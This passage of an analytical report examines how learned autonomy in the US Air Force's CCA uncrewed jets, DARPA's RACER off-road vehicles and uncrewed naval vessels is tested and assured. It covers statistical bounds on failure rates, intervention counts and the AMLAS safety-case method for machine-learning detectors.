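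The Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center, which is independent of the programme's managers, observed the exercise under a new rapid process. Normally, developmental testing first checks whether an aircraft meets its specifications, and operational testing then checks whether ordinary crews can use it in realistic conditions. Under the new process, testers collect data at exercises that the operators run for their own purposes. The centre's commander, Brigadier General Jesse Friedel, said this could inform fielding decisions "well ahead of the normal process".

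There is a good argument for this, because testing with military crews at an unfamiliar base is closer to real use than testing with a company's engineers at their own site. Early observation can also catch a problem while it is still cheap to fix.

But an exercise is a poor experiment, because the operators choose the scenarios and may avoid the ones that the aircraft handles badly, and the software may change between sorties. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit, said that its purpose is to learn and try out ideas rather than verify that the system meets requirements. The centre could reduce some of these weaknesses by recording the software version on every flight, counting every human intervention, and deciding before the exercise what would count as a failure. The public accounts do not mention whether it did any of these things at Creech.

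### Control from a fighter

In October, an F-22 pilot commanded a YFQ-44A in flight. ExecutiveGov, relaying the Air Force's account, reports that the pilot sent broad instructions and the YFQ-44A's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Shield AI says the software was Hivemind. The flight was an advance on an earlier demonstration, which had used a stand-in for the CCA. The Air Force did not report how many instructions the pilot sent, how many the software misinterpreted, or how much commanding the YFQ-44A distracted the pilot from flying the F-22.

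As with Centaur, the jet is supposed to relieve the same pilot who has to supervise it. Helfrich said that when pilots first tried the control screen, they wanted to see everything the jet was doing. After watching the software succeed hundreds of times in simulation, they asked for less information and gave broader orders. If they had seen 300 runs without a failure, that would be a weak reason to stop watching, because the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would still be one in a hundred runs, and it would apply only to the simulator.

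On 26 October several CCAs flew in formation under Hivemind and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. Shield AI announced the flight in November, and *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports it as a first for the programme. According to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*, the company did not specify how many aircraft took part or which model they were. The distance between them would be at least as useful to know, because jets a mile apart have far more time to correct a mistake than jets a hundred feet apart.

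### The YFQ-42A's missile shot

The YFQ-42A fired its first missile in November. General Atomics announced on 30 November, in *GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (2026), that the missile came from the aircraft's internal weapons bay. Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, reported on 1 December that the missile was an AIM-120 and the target was again digital. General Atomics did not name the mission software or describe its decisions during the test.

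The release is relevant to the April crash because dropping an AIM-120, which weighs about 350 pounds, instantly changes the aircraft's weight and usually moves its centre of gravity. The autopilot evidently handled the change, but one successful release is little evidence of how it would perform at other speeds or with other fuel loads. Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* reports that both aircraft were due to take part in Emerald Flag in December, their first large-scale exercise.

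### Production ahead of the evidence

The Air Force awarded the production contracts in June, four months ahead of schedule. By then both aircraft had flown with mission software and one had crashed. The missile shots, the Creech exercise, the control of a CCA from an F-22 and the formation flight all came later.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* sets a target of more than 150 combat-capable aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 in all. In October the Air Force added an intermediate target of 500 by 2032, which would require well over 100 deliveries a year after the first 150. Anduril has sized its Ohio factory to build up to 150 a year. The Air Force asked Congress for about $2.37 billion for the 2027 financial year, but the House voted to cut nearly $137 million from the research portion. General Atomics is building aircraft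 with its own money.

The U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* slides include the line "Schedule is sacred – Concurrency is expected", where concurrency means starting production before testing is complete. They also mention "risk tolerant flight test" and list as a lesson learned that experiments continued after the crash.

The Air Force has been more cautious in its software contracts. Six firms can compete for mission software work, and three of them (Anduril, Collins and Shield AI) have funding for the first of two six-month contests. The Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. It has sensibly left open the choice it knows least about. But the April crash came from the part of the system it has already ordered, and a fault in an airframe or its autopilot is harder to fix by changing suppliers.

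### The case for learning in service

Supporters of early fielding argue that the first version only has to be useful, because it will improve. Helfrich said he bristles when people ask whether the mission software will be ready on day one, since operators will receive a "minimum viable product" (the simplest version worth using) and then frequent updates. Slow software approval could be worse in a war. If an enemy switches its radars to a mode nobody has seen before, a force that needs a year to approve new software will fly with a known weakness for that long.

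The absence of a pilot also makes a failure less serious. The April crash destroyed an aircraft but killed nobody, and the same crash in a crewed fighter might have stopped the programme. Commanders may reasonably accept a failure rate in an uncrewed jet that they would reject in a crewed one. However, a CCA will still share the sky with crewed aircraft and fly over people on the ground, and a pilot's death in a collision is just as serious when the other aircraft is uncrewed.

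The best argument for buying the fleet before its reliability is proven is statistical. Ten prototypes that each fly 200 hours a year would need 15 years to log the 30,000 failure-free hours needed to support a claim of less than one failure in 10,000 hours, while a fleet of 150 flying at the same rate would need one year. The Air Force may never get this evidence if it waits for it before buying the fleet.

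But every software update restarts the count of flight hours. Jensen hopes a pilot will one day be able to report a fault after a flight and find new software on the aircraft the next morning, and Shield AI has the same goal. The table shows what a fleet of 150 aircraft, each flying 200 hours a year, could demonstrate about each version if nothing went wrong.

| Time between updates | Fleet hours on one version | 95% upper bound on failure rate |
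|---|---|---|
| One day | 82 | 1 in 27 hours |
| One week | 575 | 1 in 190 hours |
| One month | 2,500 | 1 in 830 hours |
| One year | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 hours |

A-GRA helps because the flight software can stay fixed and accumulate hours while the mission software changes. Engineers can also run each new version through thousands of simulated missions overnight, which would catch many mistakes but not those that arise only in conditions the simulator leaves out. The Air Force could reduce the remaining risk by installing each update on a few aircraft first, so that a bad update doesn't cause every jet in the fleet to make the same mistake in the same situation.

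The assumption of 200 hours may be generous. Jensen counts it as an advantage that a CCA, unlike a human pilot, does not need to fly for practice. But an aircraft that spends most of peacetime in a hangar produces little evidence, and its first long period of use could be during a war.

Payment by results may also give suppliers more reason to fix obvious faults than to look for rare ones. Suppliers receive their full licence fee only if the software provides the combat capability that operators want. Operators will notice if a jet turns too slowly on every flight, but they are much less likely to notice a fault that appears once in 5,000 hours.

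Learning from a mistake also requires knowing why it happened. A human wingman can answer questions after a flight, but at early demonstrations software engineers had to search code and results while the pilots waited. Jensen wants to ask a large language model what the mission software did and why. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Human-AI mission debrief enters Air Force through ARCADE* describes a prototype of such a tool and acknowledges that language models can hallucinate, or produce plausible but false statements. A false explanation could lead the supplier to repair the wrong part of the software, so engineers would still have to check each explanation against the flight data.

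## DARPA's RACER programme for off-road ground vehicles

Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency (RACER) was a DARPA programme to develop software that drives military vehicles off-road without a human. A vehicle crossing open country has to get over or around something every few metres, whereas an uncrewed jet meets few obstacles. The programme started in 2021 and was close to its end in January 2026, when DARPA presented the software as ready for the Army and Marine Corps. DARPA's *RACER*, the programme's official page, gives the minimum goal as off-road speeds on par with a human driver's.

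### Why off-road driving favours learning

A self-driving car can use lanes, traffic rules and detailed maps. DARPA's *Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency* (2020), a call for research on simulators, lists what a vehicle faces off-road: soil and plants that give way, hundreds of kinds of obstacle, and maps that are coarse or missing. Earlier military vehicles relied mainly on measuring the shape of the ground, with settings that engineers tuned by hand. They averaged no more than 2.5 metres per second (9 km/h) on complex terrain.

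Shape alone is a poor guide to whether a vehicle can drive through an obstacle. A lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, might detect something a metre tall. The vehicle can drive through it if it is grass but not if it is a boulder, and a height limit low enough to avoid the boulder would also keep the vehicle out of the grass. Colour would not help much, because dead grass and brown rock look alike. Whether an obstacle is passable also depends on the vehicle. RACER used a two-ton wheeled buggy and a 12-ton tracked vehicle, which can flatten a sapling that would stop the buggy.

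Higher speeds add to the difficulty because vehicles need more distance to stop. With a half-second reaction time and braking at 3 m/s², a vehicle travelling at 2.5 m/s stops in about 2.3 metres. At 13.4 m/s (30 mph), which RACER vehicles reached in 2023, it needs about 37 metres. The software therefore has to assess distant ground that only a few laser pulses have hit, and estimate what lies behind a bush or a rise.

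At the programme's launch, its manager, Stuart Young, argued that greater speed and resilience required learning (DARPA, 2020). His case is stronger than the general argument DARPA made for Assured Autonomy, because engineers had already tried autonomy without learning, and it was slow. The comparison with earlier vehicles is not controlled, though, because RACER's almost certainly had better sensors and faster computers, and DARPA's accounts of the experiments include no results for a hand-tuned system on the same vehicles.

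### From sensor data to steering

Three teams took part in the first phase, led by Carnegie Mellon University, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and the University of Washington. DARPA gave each team the same model of buggy, a Polaris RZR. Army Technology's *DARPA’s uncrewed combat RACER completes first off-road test* lists several lidars, stereo and infrared cameras, radar and motion sensors among its sensors. The sensors collected four terabytes of data an hour, according to DARPA (2022).

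JPL's software, X-Racer, could drive the buggy at up to 15 m/s without GPS or a precise map made in advance. *RoadRunner* (2024) describes how it works. X-Racer first estimates how the vehicle has moved by combining lidar data with motion-sensor readings. A neural network then labels the parts of images from four cameras as trail, ground, vegetation, rock, sky or other classes. The software uses these labels and the measured shape of the ground to assess which areas the vehicle can cross.

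In a typical design, this assessment produces a cost map, an overhead grid in which each cell has a number for how slow or risky it would be to cross. A planner searches for the path whose cells have the lowest total, and a controller sets the steering, throttle and brakes to follow it. The software repeats this process many times a minute because new ground comes into view as the vehicle moves.

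*TerrainNet* (2023), from the University of Washington and the Georgia Institute of Technology, relies on cameras. Its network predicts the shape and type of the terrain. The researchers turned these predictions into a cost map and tested the complete system on a real vehicle. Cameras have a military advantage because, unlike lidar, they emit nothing that an enemy could detect.

In these designs, the main learned component estimates the terrain, and conventional software can do the rest. But if the network rates a pond as no harder to cross than a lawn, the planner will choose a path through the pond, and that path will pass a check that rejects only turns sharp enough to roll the vehicle over.

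### Training the terrain estimate

Developers usually train such a network on thousands of images that people have labelled. In AFCEA's *DARPA Envisions Commercial Uses for Autonomous Off-Road Vehicles*, Young said that the programme did not have enough data to rely on this method and never would, because off-road terrain varies too much. The teams therefore also used self-supervised learning, in which the labels come from the data itself.

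The vehicle can produce these labels by driving. A camera records a patch of grass 30 metres ahead, and a few seconds later the vehicle drives over it while motion sensors measure the jolts. That measurement becomes the label for the earlier image. An hour of driving yields thousands of labels with almost no extra effort, but only for ground that the vehicle crossed. Because the vehicle avoids ditches, it never measures one, so the network gets plenty of examples of safe ground and hardly any of ground that would destroy the vehicle.

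*RoadRunner* trains a network on assessments made by an existing system, X-Racer. This works best in hindsight, because X-Racer can assess a slope well once the vehicle has driven closer, and that assessment can serve as the label for the earlier, distant view. However, the new network may also learn X-Racer's mistakes.

*TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) combines two methods that need no human labels. One is map inpainting, in which a network fills in missing parts of a map. Engineers can train the network to predict what lies beyond a crest by hiding an area that the vehicle eventually saw and scoring the prediction against the actual terrain. Because most crests have ordinary ground behind them, a network can score well by always predicting ordinary ground, but it will then be wrong when there is a cliff. The system also estimates its uncertainty, which a planner can use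 to slow the vehicle or choose another route.

The second method, inverse reinforcement learning, works out costs from how people drive. Let c(i) be the cost of cell i and C(τ) the total cost of a path τ. In a common version of the method, a driver chooses a path with probability

P(τ) = e^(−C(τ))/Z,

where Z is the sum of e^(−C) over all the available paths. Training changes the costs to make the paths that people really drove more probable. It lowers the cost of a cell that human drivers cross more often than the model predicts and raises it where they cross less often.

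For example, a driver can go straight through 10 metres of tall grass or take a 16-metre detour over bare ground. Bare ground costs 1 per metre, so the detour costs 16. If the network starts with a cost of 2 per metre for grass, the direct route costs 20 and has a probability of 1/(1 + e⁴), or about 2%. The driver takes the direct route, so training lowers the cost of grass. At 1.2 per metre, the direct route costs 12 and has a probability of about 98%.

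The network does not learn why the driver made that choice. The driver may have known from an earlier visit that the grass hid no rocks. Drivers also differ in how much risk they accept. The Carnegie Mellon team worked with a desert racing team to train its system, according to the National Robotics Engineering Center's *Pushing Limits of Off-Road Autonomy in DARPA's RACER Program* (2022). Racing drivers are good at judging ground at speed, but they may accept more damage to a vehicle than an army would.

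*FLINT* (2026) reports a field test comparing self-supervised training with training on human labels. The researchers drove one route on one day with four versions of a terrain network and the same planner. The version trained on human labels scored best on a standard set of labelled images, but on the route it needed seven interventions and drove autonomously 96.3% of the time. Both versions trained by newer self-supervised methods did better on the route, and one reached 99.0%. Seven is a small count. A network that averaged four interventions on that route would need seven or more about one time in ten, and one that averaged twelve would need seven or fewer about as often. Even so, the result is a reason not to choose a network by its score on still images. The vehicle was also slow, and its longest stretch without help was 810 metres in 21.9 minutes, or about 2.2 km/h.

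### The experiments

DARPA planned a field experiment about every six months and held eight in all. The table shows the results it announced for three of them, converted from miles.

| Experiment | Place | Runs | Total distance | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March–April 2022 | Fort Irwin, Mojave Desert | Over 40, about 3 km each | About 130 km | Just under 32 km/h |
| March 2023 | Fort Irwin | Over 55, 6 to 18 km each | 396 km | About 40 km/h |
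| Late 2023 | Military land in Texas | Over 30, 5 to 16 km each | Over 240 km | 48 km/h |

The main difficulty in the first experiment was recognising obstacles at speed, according to DARPA's *RACER's Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles Teams Expand to a Second Course Location* (2022). The second, at Camp Roberts in California, added steep hills, slippery surfaces and more ditches. The third experiment was the first with nobody on board, although a safety operator followed in another vehicle.

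The goals for the first phase were an average speed of 18 km/h and no more than one intervention every 2 km. DARPA's *RACER's off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test* (2023) gives 24.6 hours for the 396 km, an average of 16 km/h, which is about a tenth below the goal. DARPA combined the three teams' results, so the best team may have reached it. The second phase raised the goals to 29 km/h and one intervention every 10 km. Young estimated that an M1 Abrams tank averages about 28 km/h across country, so a vehicle that met the speed goal could keep up with tanks.

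The Texas experiment is the best published evidence that the software can cope with distribution shift. The two remaining teams, led by JPL and the University of Washington, had never driven there or seen sensor data from the site, and they got no practice before the official runs. The terrain included creek crossings, dense vegetation and hidden ditches. DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024) describes the results at night as equivalent to those by day. But the teams could improve their software during the experiment, so the total may cover several versions. DARPA also gave no driving time, so the average speed is unknown.

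None of these announcements gives an intervention rate, although it was one of the programme's two main measures. They also leave out the number of attempted runs and any comparison with a human driver on the same course. DARPA's account of the final experiment, held at Fort Irwin in late 2025, describes the software's ability to predict unseen ground but gives no distance, speed or intervention count.

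### What an intervention rate supports

Suppose a vehicle drives 100 km without an intervention. By the 3/n bound, the record is compatible at the 95% level with a rate of up to 0.03 interventions per kilometre. At that rate, the chance of finishing a 50 km route unaided is

e^(−0.03 × 50) = e^(−1.5) = 0.22.

A vehicle that drives 100 km without an intervention could therefore still, at the pessimistic end of the range, need help on nearly four out of five such routes. Someone with no prior opinion about the intervention rate would put the chance of finishing without help at 100/(100 + 50), or 67%, which is still too low for a vehicle that nobody can reach. To be 95% confident that the vehicle has at least a 95% chance of finishing the route, testers would need about 2,900 km without an intervention.

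RACER's own goal was much easier to test. Over 240 km, a vehicle that needed help once every 10 km would average 24 interventions. If the Texas runs had 15 or fewer, DARPA could have claimed with 95% confidence that the two teams' combined rate was better than the goal. The runs were therefore long enough for a useful test, and outsiders lack only the number of interventions to judge the result.

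These calculations treat interventions as independent, but a ditch that stops one run will probably stop the next one on the same course. DARPA also planned its first-phase courses so that a human driver would always have several good routes between waypoints, so the software did not have to recognise when no safe route existed.

An intervention rate also gives equal weight to very different events. A vehicle that stops in front of a bush loses a minute, while one about to drive off a bank could be lost. Developers can improve the rate by making the vehicle drive more slowly, and a nervous safety operator can make it worse by taking over early. The measure would be more useful if testers reported it with speed and separately listed the interventions that prevented damage.

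More information about the route can reduce interventions without changing how the vehicle senses nearby ground. In *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation*, Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 1,130 km of human driving tracks. The network uses satellite images, aerial lidar and maps to estimate which ground a vehicle can cross. On seven routes, a small robot with the network's map needed about 85% fewer interventions than one that planned only with its own sensors. The map helps the robot avoid dead ends, but it cannot show a trench dug after the satellite images were taken.

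The count of clean kilometres goes back to zero when the software is retrained. Young says that adapting the software to a new environment used to take weeks and now takes a day. That helps a unit that has just arrived somewhere unfamiliar, but one vehicle driving nonstop at 16 km/h would need more than a week to cover the 2,900 km. A unit that retrained on arrival would therefore probably start its mission with software that had been tested only briefly.

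### Breaching and reconnaissance in 2025

In October 2025 the Army's 36th Engineer Brigade used the 12-ton tracked vehicle at Fort Hood, Texas, to demonstrate breaching, which means opening a lane through a minefield, often under fire. The vehicle carried an M58 line charge, in which a rocket pulls a line of explosives across the mines and the blast clears a path. *RACER Autonomy Enhances 36th Engineer Brigade Live-Fire Exercise* (U.S. Air Force, 2025), a video caption, describes the vehicle as "semi-autonomous". Overland AI's software drove it over rough ground to the firing point.

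This is a sensible use of imperfect software, because the destination is clear and nobody is on board if the vehicle fails. It was also progress for the tracked vehicle, which had only followed set routes for about 50 km in the Texas experiment. But DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) does not state how far the vehicle drove, how many attempts it made, or whether anyone had to take over.

In November, soldiers from the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment used the buggies for reconnaissance while playing the enemy in an exercise at Fort Irwin. One of their sergeants said the system was "working very well for what we need it to". The exercise was closer to real use than the earlier experiments, because the soldiers had their own mission and an opponent to beat. However, RACER teams had been driving at Fort Irwin since 2022, so the exercise is weak evidence of how the software would perform somewhere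 new.

Young wants robots to replace scouts who travel 12 or 15 km into enemy territory. A vehicle that exactly met the second-phase goal of one intervention every 10 km would have a 22% chance of driving 15 km unaided and a 5% chance of completing the round trip unaided. Unless the software is now much better than the goal, which DARPA could show with the November figures, such missions will still need an operator with a working radio link.

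### What the tests left out

DARPA's accounts of the experiments describe no tests with people near the vehicles, although the risk to people off-road is larger than it first appears. A driverless car can treat nearly every solid object in its path as an obstacle, but an off-road vehicle has to drive through some of them, so engineers train it to recognise bushes and tall grass as passable. Camouflage clothing is designed to make a soldier lying in that grass look like part of it. As the network gets better at guiding the vehicle through vegetation, the vehicle has a greater need for a separate way to detect people, such as an infrared camera, and for evidence that this works. Crash records from driverless cars on public roads would not provide that evidence, because pedestrians there rarely try to hide.

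An enemy could also exploit the software. Young said that avoiding enemy forces was a "next-level skill" that would typically need different sensors and algorithms, and that the programme would focus on terrain first. He considered wrecked vehicles easy to drive around. A covered trench or a wire across a trail would be harder, because an opponent can make it look like the safe ground in the training data. The opposing side in the November exercise may have tried something similar, but DARPA did not report it.

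The developers had not prepared for barbed wire. Young had just visited a site with barbed wire fences, and the software had no class for them. Adding the class solves that problem but does not prepare the software for other hazards the developers have not anticipated. If a hazard turns up once in 1,000 km on average, the chance of meeting it at least once in the 396 km of the third experiment is only about 33%, and one encounter is not enough to train or test a network.

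Simulation could supply any number of rare hazards, and DARPA planned to spend about $6 million on the first phase of a companion programme for off-road simulators. These simulators have to reproduce both how mud and branches look and how they interact with a vehicle weighing several tons. DARPA wrote in 2020 that real-world driving was still the main way to confirm that autonomous systems worked.

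### The software since January 2026

DARPA developed the software but does not buy vehicles for the services. Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA's RACER Program Crosses Finish Line* reports that the Army, the Marine Corps and industry will now decide where to use it. During the programme, DARPA discussed possible uses with both services, including the Army's next generation of combat vehicles and the Marine Corps' uncrewed launcher for anti-ship missiles.

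The Army hosted the most prominent test since then at Fort Knox, Kentucky, on 15 October 2026. US European Command had asked whether autonomous vehicles could look for enemy forces ahead of its troops. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) reports that one of four vehicles climbed a hill, detected a possible target and stopped. Two others moved up in support, and a simulated rocket hit a target about 300 yards away. A human operator reviewed what the vehicles had found and decided whether to attack.

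The test added target detection and teamwork to the driving, but it probably demanded less of the terrain software than the Texas experiment did. OKDiario's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, which summarises the Army's report, says the operator set the route by marking a corridor of passable ground and the vehicles advanced along a track. It adds that the Army published no figures for hits, failures or response times, and that nobody has said when a regular unit might receive the vehicles.

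Companies have taken the software further than the military services have. Overland AI grew out of the University of Washington's research, and Field AI out of JPL's. Chip.pl's *Sześć kół, wojskowe rakiety i ani jednego kierowcy* (2026) reports that Overland AI raised $100 million in 2026 and has a growing production contract with the US military. In November the company showed its software driving a six-wheeled vehicle with a heavy load. It did not disclose the load's weight, the route's length or whether a safety operator was nearby.

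DARPA claims that the software can run on any ground vehicle with suitable sensors. That may be true of the code, but a cost map that is right for the two-ton buggy will be wrong for a loaded truck, which sinks further into mud and takes longer to stop. Someone therefore has to test each combination of software, vehicle and load, just as someone has to test mission software on each type of combat aircraft.

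Outside RACER, the Army in August chose six suppliers of autonomous vehicles to resupply infantry and evacuate the wounded (John, 2026, *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations*). In the same month, engineers at Fort Bragg tested autonomous breaching equipment, according to the U.S. Army's *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today’s Battlefield*. These projects are evidence of demand for autonomous ground vehicles, but not necessarily for RACER's software. A vehicle that evacuates the wounded would also have to drive among soldiers, which DARPA's published results do not cover.

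DARPA planned another test for December 2026 to collect soldiers' opinions of the Fort Knox system. Soldiers can judge whether the vehicles are useful and easy to command, but the vehicles will drive too few kilometres during the test for soldiers to judge how often they fail.

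## Uncrewed vessels and the safety case for a naval sensor

An uncrewed vessel usually has far more open space around it than an off-road vehicle, but it can be weeks away from the nearest mechanic. Seck (2026), in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys*, reported the US Navy's first deployment of a medium uncrewed vessel that October. With no lookout on board, such a vessel needs software to recognise other craft, and that software often includes a learned component. The University of York has developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building a safety case for such a component.

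### What autonomy at sea demands

Radar detects a steel freighter easily but may lose a kayak or a wooden fishing boat among the echoes from waves. A camera can help, but only if the boat appears large enough in the image. Suppose a vessel travels at 25 knots and a speedboat two metres wide comes towards it at 20 knots, so that they approach each other at about 23 metres per second. If the vessel needs a minute to recognise the boat and turn away, it must detect the boat at about 1,400 metres. At that distance, a camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view would show the boat less than three pixels wide. The same camera with a 10-degree view would show it about 16 pixels wide, but only if it were pointing at the boat.

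The vessel must also obey the international collision regulations. Some of these are easy to program, such as the rule that a power-driven vessel gives way to another that crosses from its right. The duties to keep a proper lookout, act in ample time and observe good seamanship are much harder to program because they rely on a mariner's judgement. The regulations also require power-driven vessels to keep clear of boats that are sailing or fishing, so the software has to recognise what a boat is doing as well as where it is. Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025) describe case-by-case approval of autonomous vessels in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, and expect a mandatory international code by 2032.

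Over a long mission, salt gradually dries on the camera, filters clog and antennas corrode, and nobody is there to clean or replace them. In *Autonomy & Autonomous Unmanned Systems*, a US Office of Naval Research briefing, Stack (2019) lists assumptions made in advance becoming invalid as one of the research problems of long missions. A dirty lens, for example, could cause a distribution shift for a detector that worked well in port.

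### Which functions are learned

Stack treats autonomy and learning as independent of each other, and of whether a vessel has a crew. People in the field often miss such distinctions. Spayne, Lacey and colleagues interviewed 20 people from the UK Ministry of Defence and industry for *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, and most of them confused automated systems with autonomous ones.

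The best-documented learned function is recognition. The shipbuilder HII advertises "AI-enabled contact recognition" on the small vessels it built for the US Marine Corps, according to MarineLink's *Romulus USV Passes Critical Military Test* (2026). This feature almost certainly has a learned component. HII also advertises "intelligent navigation", which could be learned or handwritten. Engine control, steering and radio links are probably conventional, because engineers can state exactly what these systems should do.

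In the UK, Thales supplies mine-hunting software called Mi-Map for the Royal Navy's remote command centre. According to Thales, machine learning recognises targets and filters the raw data for human operators (ASDNews, *Thales Secures Major Contract to Transform Royal Navy*, 2025). The operators are a useful safeguard against false alarms but a weaker one against missed mines, because they may never see data that the software has filtered out.

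### Scope and safety requirements

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the assurance of a machine-learning component into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and a section of the written safety argument. The method mainly suits components that learn from labelled examples before use and do not keep learning in service. Developers usually train camera-based detectors this way.

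*Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (Murali, 2026) applies AMLAS to naval cameras and similar sensors. Murali, a safety engineer at Thales UK, presented the framework at the UDT naval technology conference in April 2026. The need for such a framework is growing. In May 2026, Thales and BAE Systems announced a sensor mast for the Herne, a large uncrewed undersea vehicle (James, 2026, *Thales & BAE Systems Partner to Develop Advanced ISR Mast*).

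To set the scope of a hypothetical camera-based detector on the 25-knot vessel, engineers describe the vessel, its other sensors, the waters where it will operate and the harm a wrong detection could cause. They then give the detector a requirement that does not mention machine learning, such as reporting every boat at least two metres wide before it comes within 1,400 metres. They can relax this requirement if radar or a human operator can catch some of the detector's misses.

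Murali uses two methods to find hazards. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) covers malfunctions, such as a frozen video feed that makes the sea ahead look empty. Safety of the Intended Functionality (SOTIF) covers equipment that works as designed in unsuitable conditions, such as a camera in fog. AMLAS relies on this wider analysis, and the safety case includes the explicit assumption that the analysis has identified the right requirements. If the engineers forgot about swimmers, the vessel could endanger them even with a perfect AMLAS safety case for boats.

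At the requirements stage, engineers restate the requirement in terms they can measure on a trained network. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a car that must recognise stop signs. The detector must find a sign in 95% of video frames within 80 metres, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. They then replace these requirements with a single score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. The score rises when the detector finds more of the real objects, draws more accurate boxes around them and reports fewer false ones.

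At sea, a detector that processes ten frames a second and gives a false report in 1% of them would report 360 non-existent boats an hour, so the vessel would have to wait for several frames to agree before it turned. A 95% detection rate per frame appears high enough to allow this wait. If misses were independent, the detector would miss a boat five times in a row only about once in 3 million attempts. But a boat hidden by glare in one frame will probably still be hidden in the next, just as one shadow could trigger TaxiNet's guard repeatedly. A better requirement would set the share of encounters in which the detector must report a boat in time for the vessel to avoid it.

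A single score can also hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose a test set contains 950 large ships and 50 small boats. A detector that finds every ship but only half the boats has found 97.5% of the vessels. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying too much on one measure. The stop-sign example comes close to relying too much on one, although Paterson and colleagues do require developers to show that the score satisfies the original requirements.

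The detector also has to work in varied conditions. Paterson and colleagues list four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of lighting, obstruction and damage to the sign. That makes 1,728 combinations, and a naval version would have to add wave height, type of boat and salt on the lens. Nobody can test every combination thoroughly, so experts have to decide which ones matter. AMLAS requires them to justify the choice, which lets an assessor challenge it, but the choice still depends on their judgement.

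### Data, training and verification

Under AMLAS, engineers specify four properties of the data. *Relevance* means that the data resemble what the system will meet in use, so images from a camera a few metres above the water are better than those from an aircraft. *Completeness* means covering the expected range of light, weather and sea. *Accuracy* largely concerns labels, which are difficult to draw when a boat is three pixels wide and half hidden by a wave. *Balance* means having enough examples of each important case.

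Balanced data is especially hard for a navy to collect. Stack says that naval datasets are typically large but "target-poor", and a camera could film open water for a month without recording one kayak on a collision course. Engineers can hire boats to approach the vessel, or they can generate images in a simulator, but Hawkins and colleagues point out that the simulator may then need its own assurance. Careful labelling might also help a boat detector. Hawkins and colleagues cite a medical study in which a model's errors fell by 30% when specialists resolved disagreements over labels instead of taking a majority vote.

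AMLAS divides the data into a development set, an internal test set and a verification set. Images from one voyage should all go into the same set, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and a network could otherwise score well by recognising boats it had already seen.

During training, engineers choose a network and a loss function, then compare candidate models on the internal test set. For the boat detector, they would normally penalise a missed boat more than a false alarm. A very large penalty for misses would make the network classify every whitecap as a boat, and the vessel would keep turning to avoid boats that weren't there.

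Testers verify the detector on data that played no part in training. Suppose it misses 12 boats in 3,000 encounters, and all 12 misses occur in low sun. The developers collect more images of low sun and retrain it. They then need new verification data, because they have used the old results to decide what to fix. AMLAS allows for this loop, but each repetition needs more encounters with boats, and these are expensive to stage.

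### Deployment and monitoring

At deployment, engineers install the detector on the vessel and test it with the real camera, processor and steering software. Murali's framework includes health monitoring, watchdogs and fault-tolerant operation. A watchdog is a timer that restarts a program or switches to a backup when the program stops responding. It would catch a frozen detector but not one that responds on time and misses a boat ahead. A health monitor could check whether the horizon is still sharp in the image and slow the vessel if salt has blurred the lens.

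*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a full AMLAS safety case for a pedestrian detector in an automatic braking system, so the process is workable. AMLAS produces 34 pieces of safety evidence, but an assessor could receive them all and still doubt that the training images resemble the sea where the vessel will operate.

### How the burden rises as people step back

Murali calls for tighter assurance as people move from "in the loop", where they approve actions, to "on the loop", where they supervise and can intervene, and then further from the loop. The table shows how quickly the assurance burden can grow for a hypothetical navy that accepts one undetected boat in every 10,000 encounters. It uses assumed figures for how many of the detector's misses a human would catch, and the 3/n bound to calculate how much testing is needed.

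| Role of the human | Share of misses the human catches | Misses allowed to the detector | Encounters without a miss for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches one vessel and approves each manoeuvre | 99% | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Supervises several vessels | 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| None | 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

The human's share is the least certain number in the calculation. A remote operator often watches the same video that the detector processes, so glare may hide a boat from both. Radar would often be a better backup. Hawkins and colleagues also tell engineers to allow for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. A navy that claims the 99% should test it by deleting some detections during exercises and counting how many of those boats the operators still notice.

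The target of one in 10,000 is also a judgement. Paterson and colleagues suggest comparing a car with a careful and competent human driver. The naval equivalent would be a competent lookout, but a navy would first have to measure how often lookouts miss small boats at night.

Spayne and colleagues describe a related gap in how the Royal Navy assigns responsibility. Equipment authorities show that a ship is "safe to operate", while training authorities and commanding officers ensure that people "operate safely". Similarly, a civilian car needs a roadworthiness certificate and its driver needs a licence. Neither kind of assurance properly covers decisions that a vessel makes itself. Training authorities know how to examine sailors but not training data, and the usual software certificates do not suit a learned model.

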